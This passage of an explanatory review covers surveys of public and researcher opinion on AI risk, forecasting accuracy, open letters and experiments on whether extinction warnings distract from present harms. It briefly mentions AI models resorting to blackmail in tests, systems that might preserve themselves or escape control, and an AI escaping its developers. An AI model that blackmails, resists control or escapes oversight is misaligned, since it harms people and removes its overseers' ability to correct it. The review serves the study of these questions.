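International surveys by commercial firms usually recruit online. In a country where many people are offline, this produces a sample that is younger, more urban and better educated than the population, and probably keener on technology. This seems to have affected Gillespie and colleagues' headline figures. The New Times of Rwanda reported that 66% of their respondents used AI regularly. In the British probability sample from the same period, 40% had ever used a language model for any of the tasks listed. "AI" covers more than language models, but the 66% figure is still hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that in the median country 14% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI and 47% only a little. Some of the enthusiasm reported in emerging economies may therefore reflect the views of internet users rather than the whole population.

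Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Ipsos's average for nervousness about AI fell from 53% in 2025 to 50% in 2026, but the first figure covers 30 countries and the second 32, so the average could have fallen without anybody changing their mind. The share of people who think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks fell in 17 of the 28 countries surveyed in both years.

Differences in wording and translation add to the uncertainty. The Ipsos question uses "nervous" in English, the English version of the Japanese results uses "anxious", and Pew asks whether people are "concerned". A person might be concerned about AI without feeling nervous when using it. If the nearest word in another language is stronger than the English one, fewer people will choose it, and the results will understate how nervous people in that country are.

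Agreement bias also varies by country. In the Asia-Pacific region, the share of people who were excited and the share who were nervous add up to more than 110%, compared with about 90% in Europe and 78% in Japan. People in much of Asia may have more mixed feelings, or they may say yes more often. Subtracting one share from the other removes the effect of agreement bias if it inflates both equally. Excitement still leads by at least 12 points in the Asia-Pacific region, while nervousness leads by 36 in North America. Agreement bias can therefore explain some of the high numbers in Asia but not the contrast with North America.

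### AI researchers and the British public

*Visions, values, voices* (2025) is the first report on a survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues carried out in summer 2024. They compared some of the answers with existing surveys of the British public. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of the researchers who worked in industry thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the public. Academic researchers sided with the public, and were even more likely than the public to say that companies should have to get the creator's explicit permission.

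On this question, researchers in industry differed slightly from the public, in the direction the American surveys would suggest, but academics did not. Loakman and Lin found a much wider gap over copyright among their mostly European respondents, and the practitioners in their survey were also less negative than the public about AI's effect on society. Practitioners outside the United States therefore also seem to be less negative than the public about AI in general, though the gap can disappear on a question where academics have no commercial stake.

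O'Donovan and colleagues' comparison also mixes expertise with nationality, because the researchers they surveyed came from around the world and the public was British. Britons are unusually wary of AI, so ordinary people from 30 countries would probably view it more favourably than Britons do. A fairer test would compare British researchers with the British public, as Pew did for Americans.

Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than other researchers to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks in AI.

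## What AI researchers say about catastrophic risk

Researchers may expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it could lead to disaster. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about both possibilities in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

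In 2023 AI Impacts sent a survey invitation to everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of five large AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 20,000 people according to its *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took the survey, 15% of those contacted.

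### The chance of extinction

Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed that such machines would exist one day and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered a more direct question, chosen at random from three.

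| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |

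The question about extinction from loss of control drew slightly higher answers than the general question, though it should have drawn lower ones because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. On the loss-of-control question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, compared with 47% on the general question. This difference is within the margin of error, but it doubled the median. People tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or more.

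Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists (48%) still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Pew's American experts were mostly optimistic too, but that doesn't show they had ruled out a catastrophe.

On the question that nearly everyone answered, the median was 5% but the mean was 9%. In 2022 the median was also 5% and the mean was 14%. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities:

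0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 40%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The ten answers add up to 90, so the mean is 9%. If the most worried researcher had said 90% instead of 40%, the mean would have risen to 14% and the median would have stayed at 5%. No answer can be below zero, but a few can be far above 5%, and these pull up the mean.

The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean also reflects how high the highest estimates are. Neither shows how much researchers disagree. In 2023, 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance, so only about a fifth were in the range between, where the median falls.

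### How much alignment matters to them

AI Impacts also summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a short description of the alignment problem. In 2023, 54% of those asked called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Someone could hold all these views if they believed that the danger is distant, or that nobody can make much progress until more advanced systems exist.

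Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts defined this research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, not only the risk of extinction. Half of the respondents saw an extra example about bias, which made no difference to their answers.

AI Impacts asked researchers how concerned they were about eleven scenarios over the next thirty years, and they were most concerned about more familiar harms. Of the researchers, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of manipulation of public opinion. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because people set its goals wrongly ranked seventh by the share who were extremely concerned. This ranking, like the 3% of answers on existential risk in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, is compatible with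 a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a researcher may give that estimate and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

Researchers disagreed about whether AI should slow down. When asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% chose a faster one.

### The 2024 survey

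AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, and its subtitle sums up the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but by its own figures the 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents.

The respondents answered in 2024, before the AI models and safety incidents of 2026, so the survey can't show how researchers reacted to them. Researchers' expectations can change quickly. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, their estimate of when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of being possible moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by one year in the previous six.

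### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind these estimates. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his professional contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge.

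Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as an agent that might escape control, expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted a slower approach to artificial general intelligence.

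These clusters are tendencies, not separate camps. For example, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it at all. Another term, "the AI alignment problem", was known at most by name to 33%. But specialists often don't know each other's terms. More than 40% had at most heard the name of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

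Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. The evidence for this is weak. Only about 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is about four people, and some of the 26 were probably safety researchers, who know the term from their work. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it explains only about 5% of the variation in those answers. People who are already worried may also be more likely to seek out this research.

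Field's experiment tested whether reading a short text can change people's views. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four: Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the texts did not differ reliably in their effects.

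If scepticism came mainly from not knowing the arguments, the three warnings should have reduced it more than the magazine article did. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field's study could have detected only a large effect. Participants also spent only five minutes with an excerpt, which is a weak substitute for knowing the subject.

### Which catastrophes specialists expect

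*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. This can clear up disagreements caused by misunderstanding a question. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

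The specialists rated 24 kinds of risk, each person covering only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as before, and again assuming that they take practical, affordable precautions.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new precautions |
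|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These figures are much higher than those in the AI Impacts surveys, even though they cover only five years, because "catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here. It includes any harm that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable damage to something like democracy. A specialist who expects one very expensive cyberattack would put points in the top level, as would one who expects an engineered pandemic. The organisers set the financial threshold at $10 billion in a trial run, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

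With precautions, the specialists' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% both for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. They still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The five average severities in the table are almost identical, so their order means little. The specialists also differed widely on which risks worried them most. Each picked three of the 24 risks, and the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Nearly three quarters of the specialists left out even the most common choice, and its share was only about twice the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random.

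These specialists are also a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. Some nominated themselves, and many co-wrote the paper that reports their answers. Each also judged the risks they had chosen to work on, and people who devote their careers to a danger usually think it is serious.

### Researchers who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part. If those who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results would overstate the field's concern.

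AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that self-selection inflated its estimates of risk. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. In 2023, women were less likely than men to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of the field, which limits their effect on the results. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their absence would make the estimates too low.

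Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is the best evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce that figure by themselves. But this comparison includes only people who answered the survey. A researcher who thinks forecasting the future of AI is a waste of time, and who would have answered 0%, may never have opened it. AI Impacts reports that when it asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only twelve replied, and two of those said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

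Other surveys show how much the answer can vary. Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from two of the same conferences in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their response rate was higher, with 524 of 2,652 people taking part, and the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Respondents were cited less often than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but only about 5% of those eligible took part.

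In a 2023 survey, about 1,000 published AI researchers (38% of the 2,704 who answered) gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%. Even if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower chance, those researchers would still be about one in twenty of everyone invited. The true share is probably far higher, but one in twenty is already too many to claim that only people outside the field worry about this.

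### What people mean by 5%

The direct questions combined human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts did this to include futures in which some people survive but humanity has permanently lost control. It acknowledges that the answers don't show how much probability researchers gave to extinction alone, and that some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Saying that AI researchers see a 5% risk of extinction is therefore misleading.

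People may also say "5%" when they only mean "unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of the other participants.

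AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that the researchers who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher answers. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is an experimental test, which AI Impacts could run by giving half of its next sample the lightning example.

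Wording certainly affects the same researchers' forecasts of progress. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, but the forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Researchers also gave earlier forecasts when asked for dates than when asked for probabilities, as in the survey on subjective experience.

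Even professional forecasters can confuse readers this way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute had first reported the result the same way, but changed its wording after a reader objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected about a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered about 23%.

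### Whether AI experts can forecast

Building an AI system and predicting its effects require different skills, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that experts in a subject have often forecast poorly. In 2022 a forecasting tournament compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

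The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within a few years. Neither group has ever been able to check a forecast of extinction, and nobody would be alive to confirm a correct prediction that it will happen.

More recent evidence suggests that the gap does not come from superforecasters expecting slower AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), to survey computer scientists, economists and other experts every month and compare their answers with the public's. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters gave the earliest median answer, 2028, compared with 2030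 for experts and 2037 for the public. These were different superforecasters from those in the 2022 tournament, and opinions may have changed since then, but a person can evidently expect fast progress and still think extinction very unlikely.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. When the survey began, in April 2026, AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours before the end of 2027. For it to take until 2030, each doubling would have to last more than two years. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts may have had reasons to expect a sudden slowdown. Many may also have given a plausible number for each question without comparing their answers.

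Some predictions from the 2023 survey have begun to look wrong. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematics manuscripts by an OpenAI model, which the company released on 6 October 2026. Some of the results may contain errors, but if even a few are correct, AI researchers greatly underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics. This doesn't show that they underestimated AI's dangers, since they could also have overestimated them.

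Experts also disagree too much for most of them to be right. The institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most confident quarter said 81% and the least confident quarter said 30%. The average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate if the errors cancel out, but not if everyone makes the same mistake.

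A median estimate of 5% among AI researchers is weak evidence that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, but stronger evidence that the people who know the technology best do not consider catastrophe absurd. That may be enough reason for a government to look into the danger.

### Open letters

The public hears about researchers' fears more often through open letters and individual warnings than through surveys. In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, launched with more than 1,100 signatures from employees of AI companies.

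The number of signatures on an open letter doesn't show how many researchers agree with it. People can't sign against a letter, and those who don't sign may disagree, have no view, dislike one phrase, fear their employer or not have seen the text. Suppose that 20,000 people could have signed a letter and 1,100 did, or 5.5%. That count would fit equally well if 10% agreed with the letter and about half of those signed, or if 90% agreed and most of them didn't sign. Letters also spread from colleague to colleague, so the 1,100 names may come mostly from a few like-minded teams.

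Individual estimates are even less representative, because journalists tend to quote people with striking views and rarely a researcher who would say 3%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. It also reports an estimate of about 50%, with no period given, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, considers the risk close to zero.

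A signature is better evidence than a survey answer that an employee cares a great deal about the issue, because employees can face consequences for signing.

Letters can also influence what companies and governments discuss, because they attach well-known names to a simple demand. Grace and colleagues mention two letters from 2023, the extinction statement and an earlier call to pause large AI experiments, among that year's changes in public awareness, alongside governments' first steps towards regulating AI. The timing doesn't prove that the letters caused those steps. The letters don't seem to have made AI researchers more worried. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in the summer of 2022 to 38% in October 2023, after both letters appeared.

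## Whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms

The extinction statement of May 2023 irritated many people who study the harms AI already causes. Within weeks, the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI poses risks today. Researchers call this complaint the distraction hypothesis, the idea that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accuse AI companies of steering regulators towards "imaginary scenarios" while AI already contributes to wrongful arrests and wage theft.

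The hypothesis combines a claim about individuals with a claim about institutions. The first is that people who hear that AI could kill everyone will then worry less about biased decisions or job loss. Academic ethicists make this claim in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, where they say that doomsayers take the public's focus away from present risks. The second is that legislatures, funders and newsrooms do less about present harms because they are busy with existential risk. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a legislator may worry equally about present harms and existential risk but have time for only one bill.

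*Nature*'s editors were mainly making the institutional claim. The passage reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gives two reasons. Talk of all-powerful AI makes countries compete to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also lets company executives and technologists dominate the debate. Neither reason depends on what the public worries about, so an experiment on the public can't refute them.

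*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the clearest account of how distraction might work, and it covers both claims. People have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose among them.

### The headline experiments

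Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction reduce individuals' concern about present harms. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, the second (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third (June) had 4,800 Americans. All came from the opt-in platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

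Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI catastrophes, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They later decided that this question mixed two things, so Study 2 asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 asked all three questions.

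In the control group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely. Reading about catastrophes did not reverse this order. Participants rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because a catastrophe for humanity should have a greater impact than biased decisions. Many may have rated both near the top of the scale.

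The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48* | 0.00 |
| Capability, catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42* | 0.01 |
| Capability, catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31* | 0.00 |
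| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13* | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

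A P-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone, so they also report P-values adjusted for the number of tests. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the changes and the unadjusted P-values. An asterisk marks the widest interval consistent with a P-value that the article rounds to 0.00.

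If the claim about individuals is right, people who read about catastrophes should become more concerned about them and then less concerned about present harms than people who read nothing. Their concern about catastrophes did rise, at least on the five-point scale. This matters because headlines that didn't raise concern about catastrophes would be unlikely to distract anyone from present harms. But concern about present harms mostly did not fall. Six of the seven changes in those ratings were increases, including the only one that clearly survived the adjustment.

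The results also rule out a strict trade-off. If people had a fixed amount of concern about AI, concern about present harms should have fallen by about as much as concern about catastrophe rose. On the five-point capability scale in Study 3, ratings of present harms would have fallen by 0.25, but they rose by 0.12. On the ten-point scale, they would have fallen by 0.31, but the lower bound of the interval for the change is −0.11. A weaker trade-off remains possible, because the intervals for likelihood and impact in Study 3 both allow a fall of nearly 0.2 points.

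The best evidence for distraction comes from Study 2, where the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing significance after adjustment. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16, which could be due to chance. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas the participants in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, and a repeat in Britain would be worthwhile.

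### How far the result reaches

Reading five headlines was enough to make people more concerned about catastrophe, so it could also have reduced their concern about present harms, even though five headlines are few compared with years of news. Hoes and Gilardi took their measurements in a single session, and the effects may have faded within days. This limitation weakens the evidence that warnings don't distract people from present harms only if distraction builds up more slowly than alarm, which is possible but nobody has shown.

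A more serious objection is that participants never had to choose between the dangers. Some polls require this choice, and voters with one vote and donors with limited budgets also have to make it. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants in the earlier studies rank outcomes, but their published test of whether warnings distract people uses only the separate ratings.

In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about a biased hiring program. Readers then miss what the other story would have taught them, even if the extinction story itself doesn't reduce their concern about present harms. The comparison with a control group that read nothing doesn't measure this loss. To measure it, researchers would have to compare people who read about catastrophe with people who read about present harms.

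The fieldwork also took place in the first half of 2024, before the AI incidents of 2026. At that time, participants' answers about catastrophes and present harms formed two distinct groups. If an AI system escapes its developers' control and does damage, the event is both a present harm and evidence about existential risk, so people may no longer separate the two as clearly.

Because the samples were opt-in, the ratings are a rough guide to what Americans and Britons think. The comparisons between groups are more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned. Still, the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes was more careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

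### A longer text and a public talk

Bender and other critics also object to describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a chatbot "hallucinates", because they think it misleads the public about what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they paid Americans on Prolific to read seven or eight pages about AI and questioned them before and after. After excluding those who failed a reading test, they had 815 respondents.

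Four of the five reading packets used neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each subject had one version that described the systems in human terms and a plainer one. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

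The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. With both subjects combined, the results for 12 of 13 outcomes were at least 3.8 times more likely if wording had no effect than if it had one. The result for the thirteenth, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that years of such language are harmless.

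The fifth packet, "Doomsday", had a much larger effect. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of AI's dangers, and a report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. After reading it, the 97 people in this group rated AI's impact on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, while ratings in the other four groups rose by 0.05 to 0.13.

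People who read the doomsday packet also became less confident in safety testing, by 0.32 points. The questions about testing were different before and after the reading, which alone could have changed the average. But the other groups answered both sets of questions too and became more confident, so the doomsday packet probably did reduce confidence.

Hou and colleagues, who did not set out to study distraction, found that people's answers about whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts did not change after they read the Doomsday packet. This agrees only loosely with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because the answers combined what people expected with what they would prefer and did not measure how concerned they were. The packet also mentioned false information, so it was not purely a warning about extinction.

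A study of a live audience gives weaker evidence about cause and effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave the talk himself. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book the event was about. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

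About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two. They asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved up one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people matched, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

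Newcomers to the arguments moved most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about them, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up. Field's reading experiment on AI researchers also found little movement, but neither study had enough experts to show that experts are hard to persuade.

The audience was far from typical, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting rate of upward moves than if people had been equally likely to move up or down. That makes luck a poor explanation. But without a control group, the data can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of wanting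 to please him or of spending an hour thinking about extinction. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

The event shows that worried people can become somewhat more worried in an evening. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about present harms, so their results don't show whether concern about those harms fell. One question about bias or job loss would have provided some evidence.

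### Laws, money and news coverage

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institutional claim as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

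They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. Executives are prominent in many policy debates, and in the tobacco and energy industries they usually played down the danger. Companies also still respond to present harms. In February 2024, for example, Google suspended an image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

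California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job loss. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or rose, and that organisations working on it kept receiving funding.

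Most of this evidence shows that present harms still get attention, which few critics would deny. Critics argue that these harms would have got more attention without warnings of extinction. Newsom's veto is not evidence against this, because California's legislators had already spent time on the bill he vetoed. Uuk is not a neutral judge of whether such warnings do harm, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

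Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, because the two kinds of risk may call for different measures. For example, removing bias from training data could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless against a system that escapes human control. Richards and colleagues describe a direct conflict that more time or money would not remove: restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

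Existential risk does not seem to dominate news coverage of AI risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that the coverage concentrates on tangible harms, such as economic and environmental damage, malicious use and misinformation. This is evidence against the strongest form of the institutional claim, though it doesn't show what newspapers would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction.

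The warnings may also have been too ineffective to draw many people away from campaigns against present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the danger relates to their own lives. The paper comes from campaign and policy organisations that favour a different message. Even if it is right, the warnings could still have influenced a small number of officials and funders.

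Nobody has measured the institutional effect well, and funding totals alone are not enough to measure it. Suppose a foundation gives $8 million to work on present harms and $2 million to work on existential risk, then gives $12 million and $8 million the next year. Funding for present harms has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 80% to 60%. This is distraction only if some of the extra $6 million for existential risk would otherwise have gone to present harms.

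To estimate how extinction warnings affect action on present harms, researchers could compare funders or legislatures that heard many warnings after May 2023 with similar ones that heard few. They would count grants, hearings, laws and enforcement cases about present harms before and after that month. An experiment would be better. Researchers have already sent legislators different stories about AI to see which they respond to. They could send extinction warnings to a randomly chosen half of legislators' offices, then count what each half did about bias, privacy and jobs over the following year.

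Even a clear shift of money would not show whether the shift was a mistake. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which governments spend little on preventing because it is so unlikely. By contrast, Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies to *Nature*'s editors that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks regulators should deal with both kinds of risk together, and points out that the probabilities researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

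## Asking the public what values an AI should follow

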